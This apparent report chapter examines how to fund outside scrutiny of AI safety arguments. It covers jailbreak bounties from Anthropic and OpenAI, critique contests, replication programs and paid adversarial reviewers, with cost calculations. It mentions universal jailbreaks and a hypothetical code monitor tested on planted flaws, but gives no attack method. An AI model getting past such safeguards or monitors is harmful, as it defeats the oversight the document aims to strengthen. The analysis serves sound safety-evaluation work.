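AI developers already pay bounties for ways around their models' safeguards. The usual target is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions.

Anthropic held a public jailbreak challenge from February 3 to 10, 2025. It offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, and a total payout of $55,000. Four teams shared that money, so most participants earned nothing, although the average was about $160 each. Anthropic's later bounty was by invitation only, which allowed the company to respond to submissions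 promptly, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

OpenAI's biology bounties also require an application. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear ten questions on biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 to the first team to clear them with several jailbreaks. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top reward for five questions. OpenAI has since made the program permanent and private and raised the reward to $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. It also runs a safety bounty open to the public, which covers problems such as AI agents taking forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, but excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's security bounty also excludes jailbreaks and provides an email address for reporting them.

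These programs reward attacks on particular safeguards, but a safety argument also depends on other things. None of them pays someone for showing that the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. Outsiders may also learn little from the results. Wachs observes that private programs commonly require nondisclosure agreements and seldom publish what participants find. The developer can fix a flaw, but customers and other reviewers don't find out that it existed or how many people looked for flaws.

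### Whether a bounty can cover an argument

Someone who finds a security hole can demonstrate it, and anyone who repeats the steps will see the same thing. A weak inference can only be judged. The criticisms that reviewers have already made of real and invented safety arguments show how much of a problem this is:

| Criticism | What would settle it | Suitable for a bounty? |
|---|---|---|
| The invented monitor misses any flaw split across three changes | Running the monitor again | Yes |
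| Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no" | Looking at the answers | Yes, for someone with access |
| DeepMind overlooked accidents that needed no stealth, such as CrowdStrike's | A definition of severe harm | Only if the rules include one |
| DeepMind's case ignored harm from ordinary unreliability | An opinion on what the case should cover | Hardly |
| Anthropic assumed without argument that models would automate AI research first | An opinion on how much argument it needed | No |

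A bounty for provable errors would pay for many minor corrections, because the criticisms that are easiest to prove are not always the ones that matter most. The missing survey answer was a plain error, but correcting it changed nobody's mind about Claude. The danger that DeepMind left out could undermine the whole case, yet a developer could reply in good faith that its argument was only meant to cover scheming.

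If the invented developer claims that its monitor catches at least 95 percent of harmful flaws, one missed flaw does not refute the claim. The bounty could instead go to anyone who assembles 100 realistic flaws of which the monitor catches fewer than 85. If the claim were true and the flaws were a fair sample, this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Judges would still have to decide whether the flaws were realistic, and critics would have an incentive to choose the ones hardest to catch. A funder could reduce this problem by requiring critics to draw their flaws at random from a public collection of code that AI models have written.

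Duplicates are also harder to define. Two security researchers can usually tell when they have found the same hole, but two critics may attack the same assumption for different reasons, and one critic may turn a single weak assumption into ten submissions. The simplest rule is to number the steps of the argument and pay at most once for each. Critics and developers will still disagree about whether an objection succeeds, so the rules must specify who decides.

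AI makes bounty submissions harder to review. *From Reviewers' Lens (2025)*, a study of why bounty programs reject reports, predicts that reviewers will have to rely on reproducing the evidence as AI-written reports become more convincing. But a purely verbal objection contains nothing to reproduce, and an expert may need a day to see why it is wrong even if a language model wrote it in seconds.

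Requiring a deposit with each objection could deter spam. Suppose somebody generates objections at no cost, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $50,000. Each is worth $50 on average, so sending thousands is profitable. If each requires a $100 deposit, which the sender loses when judges call the objection spam, sending them loses money. A serious critic who is wrong gets the deposit back, but has to trust the judges to distinguish a mistaken objection from spam, and some critics will not be able to afford the deposit.

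### How large the reward must be

Even a well-defined bounty may be too small to pay for a search. Take the odds from the earlier invented example, a 20 percent chance of a serious flaw and a 50 percent chance of finding it, and suppose the search costs $50,000 in time and computing. A lone searcher wins the reward one time in ten, so the smallest reward that covers the cost is

$50,000 / (0.2 × 0.5) = $500,000

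If a search costs $50,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw, the searcher needs a $500,000 bounty to break even on average. Few individuals can afford to lose $50,000 nine times out of ten, so most would want considerably more than that. At the same odds, OpenAI's top reward of $50,000 would justify a search costing at most $5,000.

Competition raises the reward needed to break even. If five teams search independently and only the first to find the flaw is paid, each has about a 3.9 percent chance of winning, and the reward must be about $1.3 million for all of them to break even. On average, the funder still pays only what the searches cost, which is $50,000 for one and $250,000 for five. But it has to keep the full reward in reserve because it can't know in advance which year it will have to pay.

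A sound argument needs a larger reward than a poor one, because searchers are less likely to find a flaw. If the chance of a flaw were 5 percent instead of 20, a lone searcher would need a reward of $2 million. The required reward also rises as searches fail. After one unsuccessful search, the chance of a flaw falls to about 11 percent, and the next searcher needs $900,000. After two, the next searcher needs $1.7 million. This may partly explain why software bounties pay more as they age and still receive fewer reports.

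The calculation leaves out fun, reputation and concern about AI risk, all of which lead people to search for flaws for less money. In a HackerOne survey that Wachs cites, only 14 percent of participants said they took part for the money, and around 40 percent wanted to learn or build a career. A small bounty can therefore attract students and enthusiasts to a task that takes a weekend, but it is unlikely to attract a team that must spend two months rebuilding a developer's tests.

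### What an unclaimed reward means

If a developer cites an unclaimed bounty as evidence that its argument is sound, the strength of that evidence depends on how many people looked for flaws. In the same example, the chance of a serious flaw is still 20 percent if nobody searched, but below 1 percent if five independent searches found nothing. The public sees the same unclaimed reward in both cases. When the reward is too small to cover the cost of a search, the most likely explanation is that nobody tried very hard to find a flaw.

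The number of people who sign up is a poor measure of effort. Trail of Bits notes that the 300,000 people registered with HackerOne at the time included abandoned accounts and many who had never found a bug. The 300,000 exchanges in Anthropic's challenge are a better measure, averaging almost 900 per participant, though a few people may account for most of them. People who use the same AI tool will also tend to miss the same flaws, so five of them may find little more than one would.

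A funder should therefore ask participants to register before they start and to file a short log at the end, listing the hours they spent, the claims they examined and the methods they tried. Participants who win nothing have no reason to file one, so the funder might pay a few hundred dollars for each log and check a sample for exaggeration. It should then publish the totals, even if the methods have to stay secret. To guarantee that somebody competent will search, the funder has to pay for the search whatever the result.

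### Rewards for insiders

Outside searches are expensive largely because outsiders don't know where to look. An employee of the hypothetical developer may already know that engineers approve the monitor's warnings without reading them, but they could lose their job for reporting it.

Some American laws provide rewards for people who take the risk of reporting misconduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, someone who sues a company for defrauding the government generally receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered.

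These awards seem to work. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and the False Claims Act often applies, and 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the awards may not explain the whole gap. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, avoided this problem by studying court rulings that made awards more or less generous. More generous awards led to more lawsuits, and a larger share of lawsuits ended in settlements, which suggests that the additional cases were not mostly frivolous.

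Reporting still often damages an employee's career. In the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, 82 percent of the employees who gave their names said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. An award has to make up for this harm as well as for the effort of reporting.

Both schemes pay awards from penalties for breaking the law, and a weak safety argument is usually legal. An employee who reveals that a developer misled its investors about safety might qualify for an award, but one who reveals that the developer ignored an obvious danger probably wouldn't. A legislature could fill this gap by making it an offense to misstate the evidence in a safety argument and giving informants a share of the fine.

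A private funder has less room to act, because paying employees for confidential documents could lead to legal action against both the funder and the employees. It could instead pay for legal advice and replace lost wages for people who report through lawful channels. It could also promise a fixed award once a regulator or court confirms the report. Unlike a percentage, a fixed award gives the employee no financial reason to wait for the problem to get worse.

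## Awarding prizes for the best critiques

The sponsor of a prize contest normally promises to pay somebody, whereas a bounty may go unclaimed. The organizers of a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism, for example, said in *Announcing a contest: EA Criticism and Red Teaming* that they planned to give away all of the $100,000 they had set aside. Because entrants don't have to prove that a flaw exists, a prize can reward objections that a bounty can't, such as the complaint that DeepMind's safety case ignored harm from ordinary unreliability.

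Somebody always wins a contest, whereas someone hunting a bounty earns nothing if the safety argument is sound. A contest can therefore attract as much scrutiny to a sound argument as to a poor one. But the best entry may still be weak, so a customer who hears that a critique won first prize learns very little about whether the argument has a serious flaw.

### Three contests and what they changed

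GiveWell, which recommends charities based on how much good they do per dollar, ran the Change Our Mind contest in the autumn of 2022 for critiques of its own cost-effectiveness analyses. It received 49 entries and awarded $20,000 each to two of them. Noah Haber's entry argued that GiveWell was probably giving too much money to programs with uncertain benefits, because the most uncertain estimates are the most likely to look good by luck. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present's entry proposed several corrections to an analysis of water chlorination. Eight more entries won $5,000 each, and the remaining 39 got $500 each.

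GiveWell expected the water critique to change its estimate for one program by very roughly 5 to 10 percent. It thought the contest might move some money between programs but probably wouldn't change which charities it recommended. It later published a plan for handling uncertainty and a response to an entry on iron fortification, both listed on the EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* page.

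The effective altruism contest drew 341 entries and paid $120,000 to 31 of them. Alex Bates won $25,000 for two pieces on GiveWell's model and how to handle uncertainty. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of an influential forecast of AI progress, and Lukas Gloor won the same amount for an essay on population ethics. The contest was about a whole movement, so no single estimate or decision can show whether it worked. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who read 170 entries reported dozens of new points, but also that most people made the same points, some of which dated from 2011. The judge thinks fundamental criticism changes people over about three years without their remembering where it came from. That may be true, but such an effect would be very hard to distinguish from no effect.

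Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 in 2023 for essays that challenged its views on AI. Entrants could write about how soon AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work, or how likely people were to lose control of it with catastrophic results. The top two essays, one by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow and the other by Quintin Pope, won $50,000 each. Four others won $25,000 or $37,500. Open Philanthropy had told judges to give two-thirds of the weight to how much an essay changed their beliefs. But when a reader asked what had changed, Schukraft (2023), who organized the contest, replied in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the winning essays had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton".

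| Contest | Prize money | Entries | Entries that won money | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Our Mind | $99,500 | 49 | 49 | $2,031 |
| Effective altruism criticism | $120,000 | 341 | 31 | $352 |
| AI Worldviews | $225,000 | 135 | 6 | $1,667 |

Two of the sponsors also paid for critiques from outside their contests, and rated them very highly. GiveWell gave $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute for arguing, two months before the contest opened, that the benefits of deworming children fade over time. GiveWell expected this critique to lower its estimate for deworming by 10 to 30 percent and thought it would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in funding. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament that Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. A funder might therefore set aside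 part of its prize money for good critiques that people have already published.

Two similar, more recent AI contests suggest that attracting entries is still easy, although neither asked for critiques of a safety argument. In 2025 OpenAI ran a red-teaming contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, with jurors from frontier AI companies. Durner, who took part, reports more than 600 submissions despite slim odds of winning. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel received over 600 essays on big questions about AI and named three winners, according to *Blog prize winners*. First place went to Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher, for a proposal on how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its money.

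### How many people to let in

Economists have often advised contest organizers to admit few competitors, in some models only two, because each new rival lowers everyone else's chance of winning and so weakens their incentive to work hard. But more competitors also make an exceptional entry more likely. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) combined both effects in one model.

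*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) then measured them at TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. TopCoder divided competitors into online rooms of up to 20 people, gave every room the same three problems and allowed 75 minutes. Software scored the answers. Rooms varied in size partly because some people who signed up never appeared, so the researchers could compare larger and smaller rooms working on the same problem. Their data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests, nearly all with 15 to 20 competitors.

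Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283, but hardly changed the best score. On problems that drew on a single area of knowledge, such as geometry, each extra competitor lowered the best score by about 5.5 points. On problems that combined several areas, the best score rose by about 2.2 points, although the paper gives no margin of error for that figure.

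A safety argument looks more like a problem that combines several areas. Testing it may take statistics, computer security and some knowledge of how companies behave, and nobody knows in advance which of these will expose a flaw. That favors opening the contest to everyone. Boudreau and colleagues also cite Jeppesen and Lakhani's study of industrial research contests, in which people were more likely to solve problems further from their own field. Korpeoglu (2015) adds a theoretical reason for open entry: with more entrants, the runner-up is likely to be better, so anyone who wants to win has to work harder.

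The result may not carry over fully to critique. Everyone at TopCoder had the same 75 minutes, so the study could show whether people concentrated less, but not whether they would decline to spend six weekends on an entry. Scoring another program took almost no effort, whereas somebody has to read every critique. The best score is the right measure only if the funder needs one excellent entry. A funder who wants ten different objections should also care about the fall in average quality.

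Contests work best when everyone agrees on how to measure success. *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* (Blasco, Endres and colleagues, 2019) describes a ten-day contest to speed up a program that groups antibodies by their genetic sequences. Thirty-four people competed for $8,500 in prizes, and the winning program needed less than a hundred-thousandth of the original's computing time. Entrants could see their scores improve as they worked. Objections to a safety argument have no such score, so critics have to guess what the judges will like.

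### Who pays for the losing entries

Suppose a funder offers ten prizes of $10,000 for critiques of the hypothetical developer's argument that its coding model is safe. A hundred people enter and spend 40 hours each. The funder gets 4,000 hours of work for $100,000, or $25 an hour. At the $30,000 per person-month assumed earlier for professional reviewers, the same money would buy only about 530 hours.

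Suppose 100 people each spend 40 hours on a critique, and ten of them share $100,000 in prizes. If their time is worth $75 an hour, each entrant puts in $3,000 of work, for a total of $300,000. The winners make a good profit and the other 90 receive nothing, so someone with an average chance of winning can expect $1,000 for $3,000 of work. A contest like this will mostly attract people who enjoy the work, want to make a name for themselves or overestimate their chances, and it will put off freelancers who need the income.

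The 4,000 hours are also worth less than they seem. If each of the 100 entrants needs 15 hours just to understand the safety argument, 1,500 hours go into reading the same documents, and many entrants will find the same objection.

GiveWell's $500 payments are one remedy. In this example, they would cost $45,000 and pay for a sixth of the losers' time. The funder would have to set a quality threshold, or the payments will attract the same spam as bounties. GiveWell paid only for critiques that proposed a change that could materially affect its results. Alternatively, the funder could ask everyone for a short outline that takes five hours, then pay the ten most promising entrants to spend another 35 hours each on a full critique. That would cut the total time from 4,000 hours to 850, but judges might reject a good idea because its outline was dull.

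### Setting the rules

GiveWell directed entrants to six particular analyses, and a researcher turned the 49 entries into a list of 100 separate suggestions. A contest about the invented safety argument could ask entrants which step is most likely to fail and how much that should change the estimated chance of a harmful flaw reaching a customer. If there are several questions, the funder should announce how many prizes each will get. One commenter on the AI Worldviews results counted five winning essays about the danger of AI and only one about its timing, and thought this was disappointing for everyone who had written about timing.

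*The Creativity Contest*, an experiment on getting employees to share ideas, suggests that one large prize judged by experts may be best for getting excellent ideas, and many small prizes judged by peers for getting the most ideas. A large prize therefore makes more sense for a funder who wants to know whether an argument has a fatal flaw, and small prizes for one who wants a list of doubtful assumptions.

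Open Philanthropy set no word limit but warned that it would find essays of more than 5,000 words harder to engage with. If all 135 essays were that long, one person would need about 45 hours to read them. Open Philanthropy therefore removed entries not made in good faith, chose at least 24 finalists and then picked the six winners. The contest took six months from announcement to results, and GiveWell's took about three. Both are too slow for a model due for release in a month, so contests are better suited to assumptions that developers reuse across models. Contests also attract critics more easily when their work could change a decision. GiveWell told entrants in *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* that excellent work might change how it allocated millions of dollars.

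In all three contests, the judges worked for the organization under criticism or had close ties to the movement. They understood the subject and could act on what they read, and only they could say whether an entry had changed their minds. But people tend to prefer criticism that accepts their basic assumptions. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, Mowshowitz argued that the effective altruism contest took the movement's core assumptions as given and signaled to critics that they should hold back. The judges were willing to reward this criticism, giving the essay $1,000, but they gave 25 times as much for the detailed work on GiveWell's model and its treatment of uncertainty.

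A strong critique could delay an AI developer's product, so the funder should choose judges who don't work for the developer, including at least one who doubts its whole approach to safety. The judges' tastes will still matter. Schukraft could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different winners. A reader who commented on *Cause Exploration Prizes* found that, in that earlier Open Philanthropy contest, nine of the ten entries with the most votes on an online forum had won a prize or an honorable mention. The judges and voters may have recognized the same quality or shared the same tastes. A funder could learn how much the choice of judges matters by having two panels rank the finalists separately and publishing both lists.

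### Persuasive mistakes and hidden evidence

Contests can reward an essay for being well argued even if it is wrong. Halperin and colleagues argued that interest rates would be higher if investors expected transformative AI soon, so either the markets were mistaken or such AI was far away. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal and was confused that the judges rated the essay so highly. Other readers replied that most investors had never considered the possibility, or that news of such AI might push interest rates down. One reader defended the essay, arguing that people with a lot of money at stake had a strong reason to be right.

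Schukraft explained that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and had liked some for clearly stating a conclusion they rejected. But the announcement didn't specify which arguments they accepted, and many people will take a $50,000 prize as an endorsement. Mowshowitz, who had never thought of entering the rebuttal, expected the entrants' and judges' effort to be wasted because almost nobody would know what to do with the results. A funder could reserve a fifth of the money for the best rebuttals of the finalists. It could also require the judges to publish a sentence or two on each main argument, and pay someone to track the unresolved ones after the winners are announced.

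Contestants also have to work without private evidence. GiveWell publishes its calculations, yet several entrants criticized part of its malaria analysis that GiveWell had already revised internally without publishing the revision. AI developers disclose much less. No contestant could have discovered from Anthropic's published report that one employee had never answered its survey question. The funder can ask the developer to release some evidence for the contest, such as half of the 200 planted flaws, but the developer could not safely reuse those flaws in later tests because future models might learn them from the internet.

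A contest is most useful when a funder doesn't know what to ask. A funder hiring a reviewer has to name the claims that matter, but contestants choose their own targets, and they may come from fields the funder would never have considered. GiveWell received entries from health economists and from people in unrelated fields. It learned from one entry that it was treating future deaths differently in two of its analyses. Contests can also help a funder find people who are good at this work and hire them for the next review. Bates, who had described himself as a relative outsider to effective altruism, won money in all three contests, $55,000 in total.

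## Funding adversarial review whatever it finds

A funder who has found a good critic, in a contest or elsewhere, can commission a subsidized adversarial review, paying that person a fixed fee to attack an argument of the funder's choosing. Because the funder bears the risk that the review finds nothing, the reviewer can spend two months on an argument that may well be sound, which a bounty hunter can rarely afford to do. At the odds assumed earlier, with a serious flaw in one argument in five and half of those flaws found, the funder would pay for nine reviews in ten that find no serious flaw.

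Hardly anyone has paid for reviews of AI safety arguments this way. Several funders have paid for replication, which means repeating a published study or rerunning its analysis to see whether the result holds. Their programs are the best guide to how much this kind of checking costs and how often it finds a problem.

### What replication programs have paid for

For years, few funders would pay for replication. Lakens, a psychologist in the Netherlands, describes asking the Dutch research council, NWO, to set money aside for it (Lakens, 2016). NWO replied that replication proposals could already compete for its ordinary grants if they contained "innovative elements", which a faithful replication lacks by design.

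In July 2016 NWO changed course and announced a pilot with €3 million for three rounds. It planned to fund about ten projects a year, according to Editage, a company that serves researchers, or roughly €100,000 per project at that rate. Open Science NL's *Work programme 2026–2027* (2025) reports that a mid-term evaluation was positive but recommended keeping a separate fund because it was too soon to rely on ordinary grants. In December 2025, 27 applicants shared €5.2 million, about €193,000 each, according to VU Amsterdam's *Open Science NL grants for open science infrastructure and replication studies* (2025). Another €3 million will follow in 2027. The projects range from cancer immunology to movements in the Earth's mantle, so a combined success rate would mean little.

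DARPA, a research agency of the US military, paid for a much larger program called SCORE. One of its managers wondered whether AI could predict which studies to trust, which required far more data on replication. The New York Times (2026) reports that SCORE began in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers. They tested 274 claims from 164 papers in the social sciences. In April 2026, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that 49 percent of the papers replicated by the usual standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated the work, had announced an award of more than $7.6 million from DARPA. That works out to about $46,000 per paper, but the award also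 paid for a lot of other work.

The Reproducibility Project in cancer biology began in 2013 with a $1.3 million grant to check 50 papers. It ended eight years later, having completed 50 of its 193 planned experiments, from 23 papers (Errington et al., 2021, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*). No original paper described its methods fully enough for the team to repeat an experiment without asking questions, and for about a third of the experiments the original authors gave no help or never replied. Fewer than half of the results replicated. The first grant alone comes to $26,000 per completed experiment.

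The Institute for Replication mostly reruns other researchers' code on their data, which is much cheaper than collecting new data. It recruits many of its volunteers through one-day events called replication games, where small teams each check a recent article. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 110 articles. Teams reproduced the published results 85 percent of the time. When they made other reasonable analytical choices, 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction.

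ERROR, a program at the University of Bern, comes closest to adversarial review because it pays people to look for mistakes. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) describes the terms. A reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a highly cited psychology paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. The paper's authors get 250 francs for answering questions and supplying their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

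| Program | Money | Checks | What held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch grants of December 2025 | €5.2 million | 27 funded | Not yet known |
| SCORE | Over $7.6 million, including other work | 164 papers | 49% of papers |
| Cancer biology | $1.3 million at the start | 50 experiments | Fewer than half |
| Institute for Replication | Mostly volunteers; 13 days' work per team on average | 110 articles | 72% of significant estimates |
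| ERROR | 250,000 francs (about $289,000) over four years | 4 reviews by July 2025 | No major error in 3 of 4 |

Few of these checks have led to formal corrections so far. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that ERROR's first review found only minor errors in a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, and that the journal's editor decided they did not warrant a correction. In January 2025 ERROR announced a major error in a paper by Hehman and colleagues on police killings and regional racial bias. It recommended a correction, and the authors responded so well that other researchers held them up as models. Journals can be much slower to respond than authors. ERROR later publicized a case in which researchers warned journals in 2019 about serious problems in 172 clinical trials, and more than five years later the journals had retracted 22 of them.

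The prices differ so much because the programs do different things. Brodeur and colleagues call a result reproducible if the original data and methods produce it again, robust if it holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data, and replicable if it appears again in new data. A reviewer could check the hypothetical developer's monitor, which caught 192 of 200 planted flaws, in all three ways. They could rerun the test to see whether the monitor catches 192 again, change what counts as catching a flaw (for example, by ignoring warnings so vague that an engineer would dismiss them), or test the monitor on 200 new flaws. Rerunning the test might take a few days, but writing realistic flaws could take months, so a funder should say in the contract which checks it wants.

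### Choosing the arguments

The Dutch pilot funded replications only of "cornerstone research", meaning studies that other researchers cite often or that shape important policies. ERROR also prefers highly cited papers. A funder of safety reviews could apply the same rule by starting with arguments for widely used models, or with assumptions that several developers rely on. The assumption that planted flaws resemble real ones would meet both criteria.

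In practice, which papers get checked depends largely on feasibility. SCORE picked its papers at random, but of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on only 198 and finished 164. The work required enough time and money, and interested researchers with the right skills. The Institute for Replication checks articles from journals that require authors to share data and code, so Brodeur and colleagues warn that their reproducibility rate may be an optimistic upper bound.

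Asking for authors' consent narrows the choice of papers further. By August 2024, ERROR had selected 134 papers, but authors had agreed to a review of only 17. Most authors did not answer its emails. Malte Elson, who leads the program, explains in *The ERROR project* that it requires consent partly because it needs the authors' data and partly so that other researchers will tolerate the program. The consent requirement makes ERROR's error rate hard to interpret, because authors who agree are probably more confident in their work than those who don't.

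A funder who reviews only the arguments that developers volunteer will have the same problem. It could instead publish a list of, say, 20 recent safety arguments, draw five at random and announce the draw. Reviewers can examine the published version of an argument without the developer's permission, and the funder can report which developers refused to supply anything more. Because the draw is random, the results are also evidence about the other 15 arguments. If three of the five have serious flaws, some of the others probably do too.

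### Choosing and paying the reviewers

Brodeur and colleagues had six teams of analysts independently study what predicted how many results survived a recheck in the replication games. The clearest finding was that reviewers with more coding experience reported fewer robust results. Brodeur and colleagues think experts notice problems that beginners miss. Experts may also be better at finding the one analysis that makes a sound result disappear. The data can't fully separate the two explanations, since many review teams chose their own articles.

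Good reviewers are also hard to find. Ian Hussey, one of ERROR's leaders, told Nature that reviewers may need more technical knowledge than the authors. People with that knowledge are often doctoral students or recent graduates, who may damage their careers by criticizing someone senior. A young AI researcher who hopes to work for a developer faces the same risk. The funder can exclude people with pending job applications, prefer reviewers with secure posts, or let a third party assign reviewers. Hussey has started teaching a master's course on error detection to enlarge the pool of reviewers.

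Volunteers cost less than paid reviewers but are hard to hold to a schedule, because they have no contract with a delivery date. In *Replication Games*, Lehmann (2026) describes taking part in one event with four teammates, of whom one came well prepared, one came unprepared, one joined too late to prepare and one never came. The organizers had also given the same article to another team nearby, and both teams changed the analysis in exactly the same way. An organizer replied that much of the criticism was true and that the organizers were trying out a follow-up meeting a week after each event. Lehmann blames the format, because strangers who may never work together again have little reason to finish an unpaid job.

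Modest payments can speed up peer review. In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to different terms. With a six-week deadline, the median report took 48 days. A four-week deadline cut this to 36 days, and adding $100 for meeting that deadline cut it to about 28. Telling referees that the journal would publish how long they took had a smaller effect, except on tenured professors, who responded less to the money. Payment made little or no difference to the quality of the reports. Referees also did not slow down after the payments stopped, as they might have if the money had replaced their sense of duty.

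Cotton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial at *Critical Care Medicine*. An offer of $250 raised the share of people who agreed to review from 48 to 53 percent and brought reports in about a day sooner, again without improving them. Both journals paid for reports regardless of quality, so unsurprisingly the reports came faster but were no better. A funder could reasonably make part of the fee depend on the delivery date, but it needs some other way to get careful work.

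The fee should depend on the hours required. At the $30,000 per person-month assumed earlier, ERROR's 1,000 francs would buy about six hours, which may be enough to check the code behind a short psychology paper. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case would have cost about $120,000. If one such review in ten finds a serious flaw, the funder will spend an average of $1.2 million per serious flaw found.

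A funder with $1 million could buy eight of these reviews. The chance that none of them finds a serious flaw is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. The funder's board should hear this before the program begins, since a board that expects a serious flaw may cancel a program that is working as intended.

ERROR's main problem was a shortage of willing authors and suitable reviewers, which more money would not have solved. Its budget could cover the full fee for all 100 planned reviews and 500 francs for every paper's authors, 150,000 francs in total, with enough left for 40 bonuses at the maximum rate. But to reach 100 reviews it needed to publish one about every two weeks, and by July 2025, 17 months after its launch, it had published four. A funder of AI safety reviews should expect to run short of authors and reviewers before it runs short of money.

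### Paying one side to attack

A reviewer on a fixed fee can skim the documents, find nothing and still be paid. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines how to motivate investigators whose effort nobody can observe, and concludes that hiring two people with opposed tasks is often cheaper than hiring one neutral person.

Suppose a decision-maker wants evidence both for and against releasing a model. Searching for either kind costs an investigator $100,000 and has a 30 percent chance of finding something convincing. The decision-maker can't see how hard anyone searched, so it can base pay only on the final decision. If convincing evidence turns up on only one side, the decision goes that way. If it turns up on both sides, it cancels out and the decision-maker sticks with a cautious default, as it would if nobody had found anything.

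Now let one neutral investigator do both searches and earn a reward whenever the decision departs from the default. An investigator who has found evidence for release has nothing to gain by also looking for evidence against it, because a second success would cancel the first and lose the reward. Write x for the chance that a search succeeds, K for its cost and w for the reward. Doing one search earns the reward with probability x, and doing both earns it with probability 2x(1 − x). The second search is worth doing only if

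w × x(1 − 2x) ≥ K

If x is 0.3, the reward has to be at least $833,000. The decision-maker would pay it 42 percent of the time, or $350,000 on average, while the two searches cost only $200,000. If x were 0.5 or more, no reward would be large enough.

Two advocates don't have this conflict. Each searches for evidence on one side and earns a reward if that side wins, which happens with probability x(1 − x). A reward of $476,000 is enough to motivate each search, and the decision-maker pays $200,000 on average, which is what the two searches cost.

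An AI developer has already written the case for release and has every reason to make it strong, so an outside funder needs to pay only for the case against. A reviewer assigned to attack the argument also knows to pursue a promising doubt, whereas one told to be balanced may drop it for the sake of fairness.

The theory does not justify paying the reviewer only when the argument fails. It assumes that advocates can hide evidence but can't invent it, and that the decision-maker can judge whatever they produce. Those assumptions hold fairly well when the reviewer produces a working attack on a monitor, but an objection to a forecast may be persuasive and still be wrong. A funder can still divide the work between advocates while paying the reviewer a fixed fee, and can ask for a detailed work log to get some idea of the reviewer's effort.

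### Bonuses and inflated faults

ERROR combines a fixed fee with a bonus that grows with the importance of the error. The bonus gives the reviewer some reason to keep looking, but in a field where serious flaws are uncommon, it has to be very large to have much effect. Suppose one argument in five has a flaw, and another $5,000 of careful work would raise the chance of detecting it from 25 to 50 percent. The extra work would then raise the chance of earning the bonus by five percentage points, so the bonus would have to be $100,000 to cover the cost of that work.

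A reviewer who could earn $100,000 for finding a serious flaw has a strong incentive to describe a small one as serious. People also tend to favor whoever hires them, even without a bonus. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than those who believed they were working for the defense did.

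Replication data leave reviewers a lot of room to exaggerate. Brodeur and colleagues found that in 96.4 percent of the articles they studied, at least one statistically significant result lost its significance in some reanalysis. Only three articles lost all their significant results. A hostile reviewer could therefore have reported a failure in nearly every article, while a friendly one could have said that almost all of them survived. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success to SCORE's replications and got success rates from 29 to 75 percent.

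The Institute for Replication tells its teams that the goal is a fair test and warns them against reporting only the analyses that fail. Only 3.6 percent of teams said they chose their article because they doubted its main results, and that answer was more common among less experienced reviewers.

When reviewers inflate their findings, their real findings become less useful. Suppose 200 of 1,000 arguments have a serious flaw, and a reviewer catches half of those but also reports a serious flaw in 20 percent of the sound arguments. The reviewer then reports 100 real flaws and 160 false ones. Only 38 percent of the reports are right, and developers would have good reason to ignore them.

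A contract can limit this. SCORE's teams wrote down their methods and had other researchers review the plans before seeing any results. A safety reviewer could likewise agree beforehand on what counts as a serious flaw, such as anything that would at least double the estimated chance of harm. The contract could also require the reviewer to write the developer's best reply to each objection. Any bonus should be a small part of the pay, reward only flaws that someone other than the reviewer has confirmed, and depend on how much those flaws change the conclusion.

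### What a clean report is worth

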